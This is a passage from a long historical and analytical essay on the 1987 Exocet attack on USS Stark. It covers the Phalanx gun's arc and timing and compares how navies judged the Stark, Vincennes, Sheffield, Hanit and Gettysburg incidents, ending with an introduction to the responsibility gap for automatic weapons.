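Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, described the revised rules a year later in his endorsement of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). He wrote that they "clarified" commanders' authority to protect their ships when an aircraft showed hostile intent. He added that commanders did not have to be shot at before responding and had an "unambiguous responsibility" to protect their ships and crews. In September 1987, by Parks's dating, the United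 States also reissued a notice telling pilots in the region to be ready to identify themselves and state their intentions. It warned that silence or threatening manoeuvres could put them at risk.

Most of what Crowe described was already in the old rules, which made commanders responsible for protecting their ships and allowed them to act against an imminent threat. The change in emphasis is some evidence for Brindel's side, because the Navy would have had little reason to stress that captains need not wait to be shot at if they had all already understood this. But Stark's crew had failed to take much earlier steps, such as making a radio call and manning a gun. The old rules were clear about the call, and Condition III required the crew to man the gun.

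In April 1988 Reagan allowed American ships to help neutral vessels under attack nearby, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Authorizes Defense of Neutral Ships in Gulf*. The change did not affect how a captain defended his own ship.

None of these public descriptions mentions a required setting for the Phalanx. Parks argued that rules of engagement in general should leave the person facing a threat as much latitude as possible, because rules could not replace that person's judgement. If the revised rules followed that approach, a captain in the Gulf after the Stark attack still had to decide when to put the gun in automatic.

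## Whether automatic mode would have saved the ship

No known order told Brindel which Phalanx setting to use, so the choice fell to him and his officers. It is less clear whether that choice led to the 37 deaths. An unnamed official said within a week of the attack that the gun would have worked in automatic mode. Harry Summers, who was defending Brindel, also assumed that it could have destroyed the Exocets. Neither mentioned the ship's heading. Automatic mode would have given Stark a real chance of stopping at least one missile, but on the course she was steering, the gun might not have been able to fire at all.

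### The gun's blind zone

Stark was on a course of 300 degrees, and Sharp found that the missiles approached from about 270 degrees. So they came in 30 degrees to the left of the bow, which sailors call 330 degrees relative.

Frigates of Stark's class carry the Phalanx near the stern, on the roof of the helicopter hangar, behind the rest of the superstructure. According to NavWeaps, the gun can swing 150 degrees to either side, and stops prevent it from firing into the ship's structure. If those 150 degrees are measured from dead astern, the gun covers everything except a 60-degree wedge centred on the bow, whose port edge is at exactly 330 degrees relative. The 150-degree figure is for a later version of the gun, so the exact match may be luck. But the U.S. Naval Institute also placed the hits near the limit of the gun's arc and thought the missiles could have come in along the edge of its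 blind zone.

Other evidence puts the missiles slightly further from the bow. *U.S.S. 'Stark' Battle Damage and Fire Protection Lessons Learned* (Darwin 1988), a paper from the Navy's engineering command, describes the first missile entering the hull at 35 degrees off the port bow. The radio calls that Sharp transcribed suggest a wider angle still. At about 2108 the petty officer told the pilot that the American ship was on a bearing of 078 degrees from the aircraft, and in the next call he said 076. That put the aircraft at 258 or 256 degrees from Stark, which is 42 to 44 degrees off the bow. The pilot fired the second missile in the same minute, so it may have arrived more than ten degrees inside the gun's arc. He had fired the first about a minute earlier, and it could have followed a somewhat different line.

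The gun's position made things slightly worse. It stood roughly 200 feet behind the point where the missiles hit, so from the mount an approaching missile would have appeared to drift toward the bow. The drift is only about a degree at one mile, but it grows as the missile gets closer. A missile that started on the edge of the arc would have entered the blind zone just as it came within effective range.

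A right turn of 20 or 30 degrees would have put both missiles well inside the gun's arc on any of these estimates, and 60 degrees would have put them roughly on the beam. A frigate under way can probably turn that far in a minute or two. NavWeaps adds that the aircraft was in a blind spot of one of the radars that guided Stark's anti-aircraft missiles, so turning would have helped with those too. A left turn would at first have brought the incoming missiles onto the bow, where the gun could not reach them, so whoever gave the order needed to know where the aircraft was. The watch knew, because they had been tracking it since 2101, but the ship stayed on a course of 300 degrees.

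### How much time there was

The table gives the time the first missile needed to reach the ship from various distances. One column uses the 600 miles an hour reported in 1987, and the other uses 700, which is closer to the speed usually given for the Exocet.

| Stage | Distance in nautical miles | Time left at 600 mph | Time left at 700 mph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The pilot fires | 22.5 | 2 min 35 s | 2 min 13 s |
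| The gun's search radar should detect the missile | 10 | 69 s | 59 s |
| Its tracking radar locks on | 5 | 35 s | 30 s |
| The gun opens fire | 2 | 14 s | 12 s |
| The missile comes within effective range | 0.8 | 6 s | 5 s |

NavWeaps gives 1,625 yards as the maximum effective range of one type of Phalanx round. At 3,000 rounds a minute, the gun would have fired between 250 and 300 rounds while the missile covered the last 1,625 yards to the ship.

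In manual mode, an operator at the panel could have had most of a minute between the first alarm and the moment to fire, and then a few seconds to give the order. A trained man watching the panel who already had permission to fire could probably have managed this. If he had to ask Moncrief first, and Moncrief had to ask what the alarm meant, they could easily have run out of time.

In the first week, officials and Brindel disagreed about how much time the crew had to fire. Unnamed sources told the Los Angeles Times that even in manual mode, an alarm should have left enough time. Brindel said at his press conference that only a few seconds remained after someone saw the missile. The accounts differed largely because the sources were counting from when the gun's radar should have detected the missile, while Brindel was counting from the lookout's sighting.

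Brindel was right that the lookout's warning came too late. If the lookout recognised the missile at three miles, which is a guess, the ship had about 20 seconds. In that time his message had to reach the combat information centre by telephone, the man on the telephone had to tell Moncrief, and Moncrief had to send someone to an empty seat to bring the gun out of standby. The message never reached Moncrief. The better opportunity was at 2107, when the same lookout saw a bright light on the horizon. That was probably the launch, and someone who recognised it would have had more than two minutes.

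If someone had selected automatic mode earlier, none of these steps would have been necessary. It would have helped Stark more than it would have helped a ship with an alert watch, because almost every step that depended on a person went wrong on Stark.

### The second missile

Even if the gun had missed the first missile, it might have stopped the second, which hit 20 to 30 seconds later. A post on RallyPoint, a forum for American service members and veterans, gives the distance of the second launch as 15.5 nautical miles. The source is weak, but the timing supports the figure. From that distance the missile would have flown for about 92 to 107 seconds, about 40 to 50 seconds less than the first. If the launches were 70 seconds apart, as the Pentagon said, the hits should have been 22 to 29 seconds apart, which agrees with Sharp's estimate.

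When the first missile hit, the second was therefore about three to five nautical miles away. The gun's tracking radar could have locked on to it, but the missile was still too far away for the gun to fire. In automatic mode, the gun could have engaged the missiles one after the other.

Ammunition might have run short, but the gun could still have fired at both missiles. Firing at the first missile all the way from two miles would have used 600 or 700 of the gun's 990 rounds, and reloading took at least ten minutes. The remaining rounds would have lasted six to eight seconds, enough for a burst at the second missile in the last mile.

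The first hit would probably not have put the gun out of action. Darwin reports that after the fires the Phalanx was the only part of the ship's combat system still working, and that an operator had to control it from the panel near the mount. The ship kept her electrical power throughout. Brindel said the first hit knocked out the ship's electronics. If that included the panel in the combat information centre, nobody there could have ordered the gun to fire at the second missile, but a gun already in automatic mode would not have needed the order.

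Stopping only the second missile would not have prevented the fire from the first one's propellant, which Sharp's investigators thought did more damage. But according to Darwin, the second explosion made the fire worse. It tore open the ship's side and let in air, destroyed three valves the crew needed to isolate damaged parts of the firefighting water main, and scattered bedding and other flammable material. Without the second explosion, some of the 37 men killed would probably have lived, though nobody can say how many.

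### Brindel's complaint about the sensors

Brindel blamed the ship's radars and electronics in a letter of November 1987, which appeared in the independent weeklies Navy Times and Defense News. The letter was his first long defence and, as the Los Angeles Times pointed out, it contradicted Sharp's findings.

The best evidence for Brindel concerns the SLQ-32, a receiver that detects and identifies other radars. It should have recognised the radar in the Exocet's nose and shown a missile symbol on its screen. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, two men were operating the receiver and neither saw a warning. Its software contained the Exocet's characteristics, but they may have been wrong or out of date, a problem the Navy had admitted. The pilot may also have tried to jam it.

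The main operator had turned off the receiver's audible missile alarm because, he said later, it went off too easily and distracted him from analysing other signals. Electronic warfare specialists insisted that the symbol on the screen was very hard to mistake, but he may have looked away to answer Moncrief. If left on, the alarm could have warned the crew while he was looking elsewhere, but only if the software recognised the missile. Brindel's argument depends on the software having failed to recognise it, and the published evidence does not settle whether it failed.

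The air-search radar did not clearly show the missiles either. The institute thought the radar should have shown the first one separating from the aircraft, but an Exocet is only about 14 inches across. According to Sharp, another operator twice reported a surface contact about ten miles ahead that did not exist. Those reports may have made the watch more willing to believe that the light the lookout saw was a ship.

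A Navy trial held off Puerto Rico three days before the attack also supports Brindel. The institute reports that an Aegis cruiser and a frigate of Stark's class at times lost track of incoming missiles during simulated Exocet attacks. The Navy later rated its defences against the latest Exocet as only "adequate", although it was confident that such frigates could detect and track missiles arriving together from one direction. The crews in the trial presumably expected the attacks and could still lose a missile, so it is unfair to assume that an attentive watch on Stark would have seen one.

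The air-search radar's automatic tracker was broken. If it had been working, it might have helped someone notice the aircraft's turn. But by the captain's own testimony, the crew had not reported the fault, and he cannot reasonably complain that the tracker failed him unexpectedly if he knew it was broken.

The larger problem with the letter is that the crew did not need to detect a missile to prepare for one. They had followed the aircraft continuously for about six minutes before the pilot fired. At 2102, the receiver that may have missed the missiles had detected the aircraft's radar locking on to the ship. With that information they could have turned the ship, called the captain and manned the gun. Poor missile detection may explain why nobody reacted between 2107 and 2109, but not why the weapons were unready at 2107.

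Brindel's argument also weakens the case for keeping the Phalanx in manual. The gun had its own radars, so in automatic mode it could have fired even if the SLQ-32, the air-search radar and the lookout had all missed the missile. A captain who could not rely on his other sensors had a good reason to want a gun that did not depend on them. But Brindel seems to have learned only afterwards how badly they had performed.

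The gun's own radar might also have failed. The institute suggested that the radar was searching in standby and detected nothing. If so, the missiles may have been in the blind zone, or the radar may have missed them. But it is unclear whether the gun would have alerted anyone while in standby.

### How well the Phalanx worked

Phalanx did well in early tests. According to NavWeaps, the Navy fired several kinds of missile at an unmanned destroyer, the former Alfred A. Cunningham, and a prototype Phalanx shot them all down. In trials aboard the destroyer Bigelow in 1977, the gun picked out small targets resembling missiles against nearby islands, despite heavy jamming. The Navy fact sheet on GulfLINK reports that the gun exceeded its specifications for maintenance and reliability, meaning that it seldom broke down, but does not give the proportion of missiles the gun hit.

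No public source gives a hit rate for the year of tests after the Falklands War. NavWeaps reports that some of the targets carried live warheads and that the lessons went into the next version, Block 1. Stark did not have that version. *Coherent Data Collection Efforts in Support of Phalanx*, by Rzemien and Roulette, says the Navy wanted Block 1 to search a larger area, fire at a higher rate, carry more ammunition and engage faster targets. The Exocet was subsonic, so the older version's limit against faster targets may not have mattered on Stark.

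Rzemien and Roulette worked at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which advised the Navy on the gun's radar. They explain that a radar looking for a small, low target has to separate it from strong echoes off the sea, and that real conditions can be harder than the models predict. At an island off California, echoes from land were at least ten times stronger than the designers' model had allowed for. Stark was in open water, so land was probably not a problem, but the radar would still have had to distinguish a missile from the waves.

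Results from combat are less encouraging than the tests. Schulte's Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *An Analysis of the Historical Effectiveness of Anti-Ship Cruise Missiles* (1994), compiles attacks from 1967 onwards. It separates ships that used their defences from ships that, like Stark, had defences but did not use them because of surprise, inattention or faulty equipment.

| Target | Missiles that hit, all years | Missiles that hit, after 1982 |
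| --- | --- | --- |
| Ships that did not use their defences | 68% | 63% |
| Ships that did | 26% | 45% |

If two missiles' chances of hitting are independent, a ship escapes both about 10 per cent of the time when she doesn't use her defences and 54 per cent when she does. With the later figures, using them raises her chance of escaping both from 14 to 30 per cent. The comparisons are rough because Schulte combined very different ships and weapons, and two missiles fired at one ship by one pilot are hardly independent. They suggest that defending Stark would have helped a good deal but would not have made her safe.

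Even these figures may overstate the gun's effectiveness, because the ships that escaped mostly did so by other means. Schulte found that whenever an alert crew used chaff or similar decoys, every missile in the salvo missed. He could confirm only one case in which a ship's missiles or guns had shot down an incoming missile. That was probably HMS Gloucester's success in the 1991 Gulf War, which NavWeaps calls the first time a ship's missile had done so in combat. So it seems that no Phalanx had shot down an anti-ship missile in combat by 1994. Schulte cautioned that most of the guns and missiles in his data had to be fired manually, so the record does not show how well an automatic gun would do.

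Judging by its record, chaff was more likely than the Phalanx to save Stark. Officials told the Los Angeles Times in the first week that the Phalanx was the ship's only realistic defence, because the pilot had fired from 11 or 12 miles and chaff or jamming would have taken too long. He actually fired the first missile from about twice that distance. Stark's crew armed the chaff launchers but never fired them. The U.S. Naval Institute thought that armed launchers could have produced a full cloud within seconds, and that it could have worked even at a very late stage.

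### Three alternatives

Putting the gun in automatic would, by itself, have required the least of the watch. One person could have done it at any time in the previous hour, and nobody would then have needed to notice the aircraft's turn or see a missile. But it would have worked only if the missiles were inside the gun's arc, its radar could find them, and its aim was good enough despite the miswired circuit and the missed calibrations. If the missiles came from 270 degrees, as Sharp estimated, the gun may well not have fired. The radio calls suggest a better angle, at least for the second missile. Even so, this step alone seems unlikely to have given the ship better than an even chance of avoiding both hits.

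Turning the ship as well would have removed the doubt about the arc, leaving only the doubts about the gun. It would also have required someone to regard the aircraft as dangerous by about 2107 and tell the bridge which way to turn. Officers alert enough to do that would probably have fired the chaff too, as the crew of Coontz had prepared to do. The ship's chances would therefore have been considerably better in this version, but much of the improvement would have come from a more alert watch rather than the gun's setting.

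An early radio warning could have prevented the attack. At 2103 the pilot was about four minutes from firing, and he apparently did not want to hit an American ship. Summers noted that earlier pilots had turned away when American crews warned them. If this pilot had done the same, the blind zone, the wiring and the SLQ-32's software would not have mattered.

The main doubt about an earlier radio warning is whether the pilot would have heard it. His superiors said he was monitoring the international channels and heard nothing, yet Stark called him twice at 2108. Either their account was wrong, or he was not listening on the military distress frequency Stark used, or he had stopped paying attention to the radio by then. An earlier call on that frequency alone might have failed too. But the rules of engagement also listed the civil distress frequency and a marine channel, and four minutes was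 long enough to try all of them. An earlier warning, which the petty officer proposed, would probably have been the most useful single step.

### Doubt and blame

Dereliction did not require harm, but the doubt about whether the gun would have saved the ship matters to the more serious accusation that the officers caused 37 deaths by leaving it off automatic. The evidence supports only the weaker claim that they gave up a chance of saving some or all of the men, and that the chance would have been substantial if they had also turned the ship.

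Even without knowing whether the gun would hit an Exocet, Moncrief could have seen before the attack that it was more likely to do so with an operator and a clear field of fire. Having someone at the panel and turning the ship had almost no downside, so both precautions could be worth taking even if the gun would probably still miss. But automatic mode carried some risk of shooting down a friendly aircraft, and a captain had less reason to accept that risk if the gun could stop a missile only occasionally.

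Brindel also had less right than anyone to cite doubts about the gun's aim, because some of those doubts arose from his own ship's missed calibrations and unreported test failures. But he could fairly cite the uncertain performance of Block 0, for which he was not responsible.

Moncrief's "No, wait" about the radio call is easier to connect with the deaths than anyone's failure to select automatic mode. Nobody can prove that the pilot would have answered, but a call would not have endangered friendly aircraft or depended on a gun that might miss.

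## How failing to fire and firing wrongly have been judged

The Navy ended the careers of Stark's captain and tactical action officer for leaving their ship undefended. Less than fourteen months later, on 3 July 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in the southern Gulf, killing all 290 people on board, and the Navy punished nobody. The two outcomes give some support to the idea that an officer fares better after firing at the wrong aircraft than after firing too late, though other cases weaken it. Vincennes's captain may have learned this from the Stark case, but nobody has documented such a link.

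### Iran Air 655

General Crist, who had appointed Sharp, chose Rear Admiral William Fogarty to investigate. Fogarty had much better records than Sharp because Vincennes carried Aegis, a system that combines a ship's radar, computers and weapons. Its tapes had recorded the aircraft's path and many of the operators' actions second by second.

Fogarty's report, published by the U.S. Department of Defense, describes a crew already in battle. Iranian gunboats had fired at the ship's helicopter that morning. Captain Will Rogers approached them, got permission to engage and opened fire. Four minutes later, Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport the Iranian military also used. The flight was 27 minutes late. During the roughly seven minutes it was in the air, one of the cruiser's guns jammed. To aim the other, the ship turned so sharply at 30 knots that books and loose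 equipment fell off the consoles.

An operator briefly picked up an identification code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The airliner never sent that code. Fogarty thought the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the operator's equipment was still set to receive signals from around the runway. But word that an F-14 was approaching spread through the combat information centre. One officer jumped up and said the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. In the last half-minute before Rogers decided to fire, another operator reported that the aircraft was descending, although the tapes show that it was climbing. Rogers turned his firing key, and two missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, eight miles from the ship.

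The Phalanx played no part in shooting down the airliner, which never came near its range. One of the cruiser's two guns was broken, and the other was in automatic mode with "hold fire" on, which presumably let it search and track but not shoot. If Stark's gun had the same feature, her crew could have made it almost completely ready without yet letting it fire at anything. People mistakenly fired the missiles that destroyed the airliner, and they had several chances to stop. Rogers had to turn a key, and his operators had to press several buttons in the right order, which one officer repeatedly got wrong before he succeeded.

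### Why the Navy punished nobody

Fogarty concluded that the shootdown was not the result of "any negligent or culpable conduct" by American naval personnel. Rogers had only about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. Under the rules of engagement, his primary responsibility was to defend his ship against an attack or the threat of an imminent one. Fogarty also credited him for holding his fire at 20 miles, after his superior had agreed he could shoot if the aircraft ignored a warning.

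Admiral Crowe wrote that Rogers "did what his nation expected of him". He held Iran mainly responsible, for letting an airliner fly into a gun battle.

Crist was slightly harsher, criticising Rogers's main adviser on air threats for telling him that the aircraft was descending without checking his own display, where a quick glance would have shown it climbing. Crist also issued an administrative censure, probably to this adviser, though censors blacked out the recipient's name in the fuller copy of the endorsements from the U.S. Department of Defense. Crowe objected to the censure, a private, non-punitive letter meant to help an officer improve. He argued that it could hardly serve that purpose amid so much publicity, and he thought the man's performance was not culpable. Frank Carlucci, by then the defence secretary, said that the censure should be withdrawn.

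Rogers stayed in command until 1989, and the Navy later awarded him the Legion of Merit for his service as the ship's captain.

The false reports of a descent matter because they had been part of the public defence of Rogers from the start. Soon after the shootdown, Crowe told the public that the aircraft had been descending at 7,500 feet and flying at 520 miles an hour. According to leaks from the investigation reported by Time, it was at about 12,000 feet, climbing, and flying at about 400 miles an hour. In his endorsement, Crowe accepted the new facts but kept the conclusion, because he thought this one report was unlikely to have been decisive. Crist thought that the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". If Crist was right, the adviser's failure to check his display may have caused 290 deaths, and withdrawing even a private letter to him looks very lenient.

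The two captains' situations differed enough to justify some difference in treatment. Crowe called reliance on subordinates "an absolute necessity" in battle, whereas naval officials had counted Brindel's reliance on his watch team against him. But Rogers was in the combat information centre, fighting gunboats, and had less than four minutes to act, while Brindel had an hour and was not in combat.

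The different treatment of the officers under them is harder to justify. Moncrief missed on his radar that an aircraft had turned toward the ship, and the adviser on Vincennes missed on his display that an aircraft was climbing. Both believed something other than what their screens showed. Navy doctors who helped Fogarty called this "scenario fulfillment", meaning that people under stress unconsciously distort what they see to fit what they expect. The Vincennes crew expected an attack, and Stark's watch expected a harmless flight past. Fogarty treated the Vincennes crew's expectation as reducing their blame, while Sharp treated Moncrief's as part of his fault. Moncrief was under less pressure, though, and he also had to answer for the delayed radio call and the empty seats in his combat information centre.

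Fogarty's wording helps explain the result. He judged Rogers by the information "available to and used by" him, which included the false reports. He also wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had used only the data in the ship's computers. Sharp, by contrast, held Stark's officers responsible for what they could have seen or asked about but had not.

Some of the pressure that excused Rogers came from a gunfight he had asked permission to start. Fogarty recorded that Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters during the fight, which the rules allowed only in limited circumstances, such as pursuing an attacker who was still a threat. He found that Rogers had applied the rules correctly, because the boats had fired first and then closed on his ship. If that finding is correct, the pressure excuses a good deal. But someone who thinks Rogers should have let the gunboats go could say that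 he helped create his own emergency, much as Brindel had helped create his ship's unreadiness.

Fogarty looked higher up the chain of command than Sharp had. He made the admiral commanding the joint task force in the Gulf a party to the investigation, along with Rogers and two of his officers, while all of Sharp's parties had served on Stark. This gives some support to Brindel's complaint that Sharp's investigation did not go high enough, but the admiral's role in 1988 differed from Bernsen's in 1987. The admiral had agreed to the engagement, so Fogarty had a specific decision to examine. Bernsen is not known to have made any such decision on the night of the Stark attack.

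### Whether the Stark case led to Vincennes

In his report, Fogarty listed "The Stark incident" among 16 things on which he thought Rogers had primarily based his decision. He also named "the thought of the Stark incident" among the human factors that a reviewer had to consider. The attack had also led to the revised rules of engagement. So there is good evidence that the attack on Stark affected how American officers approached unknown aircraft in 1988.

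But the U.S. Department of Defense report lists 16 indicators that Rogers recalled, and the attack on Stark is not among them. He mentioned the F-14s recently moved to Bandar Abbas, the unanswered warnings, and the reported speed and descent. His air-threat adviser recalled six more, none of which was Stark. Fogarty may have taken the reference to Stark from testimony that the Pentagon has not released, or added it because he assumed every captain in the Gulf had the attack in mind.

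The uncensored parts of the released report don't mention what happened to Brindel, Moncrief or Gajan. The phrase "the Stark incident" most naturally refers to the two missiles that hit the ship and the 37 sailors who died, which would have worried any captain even if the Navy had punished nobody. There is no evidence in the released report that Rogers or his officers had thought about the punishments, and such evidence would be needed to show that the punishments encouraged him to fire. Brindel's disgrace was in the newspapers for months, so it is reasonable to guess that captains noticed and learned that doing too little could end a career, but any effect on Rogers's motives remains a guess.

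Some of the suspicion that led to the shootdown was also older than the attack on Stark. A supplement to the force's standing orders, dated September 1986, described a terrorist or suicide attack as the most serious threat. It warned that the attacker would probably be an aircraft or boat that seemed to behave normally until the last moment. An officer who took that warning seriously would have taken little reassurance from an ordinary-looking flight, even if Stark had never been attacked. The same passage said there was less danger of open attack by Iranian or Iraqi military aircraft, although "that threat, too, is serious". This helps Brindel a little, because his superiors had ranked the kind of attack that killed his men below a terrorist or suicide attack in their written orders.

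Fogarty's report also contains something that censors removed from Sharp's. After the instruction not to stop at one step, the standing orders listed what a crew could do if a pilot ignored the radio:

- lock a fire-control radar on to the aircraft
- manoeuvre to "unmask weapons", which means turning so that the ship's own structure does not block them
- fire flares or flash searchlights
- train the guns
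- fire warning shots

The identical opening suggests that this list was also in force in May 1987. If so, turning the ship was a written option for Stark's officers, and much of what Vincennes's crew did before firing followed instructions that predated the post-Stark reforms.

The best evidence against a strong effect from the Stark attack is the decision made by the captain of USS Sides. His ship, a frigate of the same class as Stark, was about 18 miles from Vincennes and tracked the same airliner. He judged that it was not a threat, based on how far from his ship it would pass, the limited ability of F-14s to attack ships, the absence of any radar signal from the aircraft, and earlier flights. He worked under the same rules as the captain of Vincennes and presumably remembered Stark just as well. His decision was easier because the aircraft was not flying toward his ship, but it shows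 that an officer who knew about Stark could still judge correctly.

By then, American crews had come to warn aircraft often. Between 2 June and 2 July 1988 they issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners. The crew of USS Halyburton challenged a British Airways flight landing at Dubai and told it to turn. The turn caused a near miss with another civilian aircraft, and the American embassy apologised. Fogarty gave no figures from before the attack on Stark, so the size of the change in crews' behaviour is unclear.

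Unlike Stark's watch, which had failed to warn a pilot in time, Vincennes's crew warned one repeatedly, without result. Vincennes and Sides sent nine warnings, five on a military frequency and four on the civilian distress frequency. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy after take-off to monitor the civilian frequency. He also found the standard warnings ambiguous because they did not tell pilots exactly which aircraft the ship was calling. Several of the military warnings addressed an "Iranian fighter" or an F-14, so an airline pilot would hardly have thought they were meant for him even if he had heard them. Silence in answer to a radio call was therefore weak evidence of hostility in 1988, and would have been in 1987 if Stark's crew had called earlier and heard nothing.

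### Sheffield and Hanit

The closest precedent for Stark is HMS Sheffield, a British destroyer that was also not ready to defend itself when it was attacked in the Falklands War. On 4 May 1982 an Argentine aircraft hit it with an Exocet, killing 20 men, and the ship later sank. The Royal Navy's board of inquiry did not publish its full findings at the time, and the Guardian reported them in 2017.

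Many of the board's findings about Sheffield resemble those in Sharp's report on Stark. The officer in charge of air defence had left the operations room and was having coffee, and his assistant had gone to the toilet. Another destroyer, HMS Glasgow, detected the approaching aircraft and passed on a warning, but the warfare officer on watch in Sheffield did not react. Nobody called the captain, fired chaff or brought the crew to action stations. Sheffield was also transmitting by satellite, which interfered with the equipment that could have detected the aircraft's radar.

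The board found two of Sheffield's officers negligent, but the Royal Navy did not court-martial or otherwise discipline them. Sheffield's captain, Sam Salt, later became a rear admiral. The Guardian suggested that the authorities had not wanted to spoil the national mood after the victory. The case suggests that navies do not always punish officers for leaving a ship undefended. Sheffield's officers had, if anything, less excuse than Stark's, because Britain was at war with Argentina and they knew that Argentine pilots were trying to sink them.

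The Israeli corvette Hanit is a closer match in one respect, because her automatic defence was reportedly switched off. On 14 July 2006, during Israel's war with Hezbollah, an anti-ship missile fired from Lebanon hit her off Beirut and killed four sailors. Hanit carried a Phalanx and Barak missiles, both designed to shoot down incoming missiles. According to press accounts of the Israeli military's inquiry, the crew were not using these defences because the navy did not think Hezbollah had anti-ship missiles of this kind.

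If that is right, people ashore were more at fault in Hanit's case than in Stark's. Brindel's superiors had warned him of the danger, whereas Hanit's captain was apparently relying on an official picture that did not include it. Press accounts mention disciplinary action against Hanit's officers, but the Israeli military kept much of its inquiry secret, so it is unclear whether it disciplined anyone for the setting itself, for failing to tell the captain about it, or for more general unreadiness.

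### Gettysburg

In a recent case of firing wrongly, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18 fighters in the early hours of 22 December 2024. The fighters were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, whose pilots had been attacking the Houthis, an Iran-backed movement in Yemen. The first missile destroyed a jet, whose two airmen saw it turn toward them and ejected just in time. The second passed one or two plane-lengths behind another jet, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The crew had also targeted a third aircraft but did not fire at it.

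The Navy's investigators described many failures before the launch. The data link that showed ships and aircraft one another's positions had been unreliable for weeks, and that evening it was down from about six until just after nine. The system for recognising friendly aircraft also had faults. The cruiser and the carrier had spent nearly 60 per cent of their time at sea apart, so their crews had practised together less than they could have. That night, some people on Gettysburg believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed, and the crew labelled the returning jets "unknown". Someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement, the officer leading the battle watch did not order anyone to cease fire.

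The War Zone's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* notes that the cruiser had one of the most modern versions of Aegis and far more advanced sensors than Vincennes, which makes the mistake harder to understand. But the better equipment may have made the crew less inclined to question it. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*, the investigators thought the crew had relied too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology. The crew of Vincennes, by contrast, ignored the correct altitude on their computers and believed what they heard from one another.

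The investigators were much harder on Gettysburg's captain than Fogarty had been on Rogers. They called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and wrong given the "totality of information" available to the crew. That is a stricter test than Fogarty's. If Fogarty had applied it to Rogers, he would have had to count against him the tapes showing a climbing airliner and an officer's suggestion that the aircraft might be commercial. The investigators also said that Gettysburg's captain had low situational awareness and that his watch could not help him regain it. Fogarty described something similar on Vincennes but presented it mainly as a reason to excuse the captain.

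Some of the difference is justified. Gettysburg's captain fired at aircraft from his own strike group, whose flights he should have been able to follow. He was not manoeuvring against gunboats at close range, although he was in a combat zone where the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times in just over a year. The Navy may also have become more willing to criticise such decisions since 1988, but one case is not enough to tell.

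It is unclear whether the Navy dismissed Captain Justin Hodges afterwards. Air Force Times says that he was "relieved from his post in January 2025", but navies also use "relieved" for an ordinary handover. *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident* (2025) reports that he finished his tour and handed over at a change-of-command ceremony on 30 January. According to The Washington Times (2025), he had served a standard two years, and the censored report does not indicate whether the Navy fired him for cause.

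The official summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) refers only to "appropriate accountability actions". But in another case from the same deployment, it says the carrier's captain was removed for loss of confidence after a collision in which nobody died. This suggests the Navy would have announced a similar removal of Hodges. He may still have received a reprimand or lost a promotion without an announcement. A Navy official told Task & Purpose that he felt no "obligation to publish those results to the world".

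The secrecy had already caused trouble inside the Navy. Accounts by the airmen who had ejected reached social media, and the investigators found that the crew were upset by an apparent lack of accountability and by the absence of any action to prevent a recurrence. In 1987 the Navy announced its punishments of Stark's officers, along with Kelso's reasons for leniency, within about ten weeks of the attack, which allowed people to debate the decision.

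Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who signed off on the Gettysburg investigation, wrote, "I failed to effectively assess the total risk" that had built up in the strike group. No superior is known to have made a similar admission after Stark. His statement makes it easier to believe that the investigators were not simply looking for the most junior person to blame, though it does not make the captain's decision any better.

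### The five cases together

| Ship | Act or omission | Weapon setting | Deaths | Finding | Known sanction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sheffield, 1982 | Did not defend herself against an Exocet | Weapons not ready; no automatic gun | 20 | Two officers negligent | None |
| Stark, 1987 | Did not defend herself against two Exocets | Phalanx in standby | 37 | Officers failed to keep the ship ready | Two reprimands and a letter of admonition; two careers over |
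| Vincennes, 1988 | Shot down an airliner | One Phalanx broken, one in automatic with "hold fire" on; missiles fired by the captain's key | 290 | No negligence or culpable conduct | None; the defence secretary told Crist to withdraw a private letter |
| Hanit, 2006 | Did not stop an anti-ship missile | Missile defences reportedly off | 4 | Navy had not expected the weapon, according to press accounts | Disciplinary action reported; details uncertain |
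| Gettysburg, 2024 | Shot down an American fighter | Missiles fired on the captain's decision; system settings not public | 0 | Decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" | Unspecified "accountability actions" |

Neither the number of deaths nor the kind of mistake determined the punishment. The incident with the most deaths led to no punishment. The Royal Navy let off the officers who had failed to defend Sheffield, while American investigators condemned a captain for wrongly firing in 2024, so failing to fire has not always been treated more harshly than firing wrongly.

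The American navy of the late 1980s may still have been more forgiving toward captains who acted than toward those who did not. Stark and Vincennes fit this weaker claim, but they differ in almost everything else that might affect a verdict, including the pressure on each captain and the time he had to decide. Stark's dead were American sailors, while those on the airliner were mostly Iranian civilians, whose families had little influence on the Pentagon. Two cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most.

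The cases are also a poor sample, because each became known through a disaster. Many ships must have sailed with a Phalanx in standby and an unmanned watch station without being attacked, and other captains must have come close to shooting down an airliner. How their superiors treated them would better show what navies punish, but such cases rarely produce a public report.

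## What responsibility for leaving an automatic weapon off requires

Most philosophical writing on blame and automatic weapons is about weapons that attack the wrong target. Stark's gun did not fire, which makes it easier to find people to blame. It is harder to show that any of them had a duty to put the gun in automatic mode.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias named the usual worry in a 2004 article, *The responsibility gap*. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does, because one of them controls it and can foresee how it will behave. Matthias was concerned with machines that learn, which keep changing their own rules after they leave the factory. Eventually neither the maker nor the operator can predict what such a machine will do. If it then harms someone, he argued, neither had enough control to deserve the blame.

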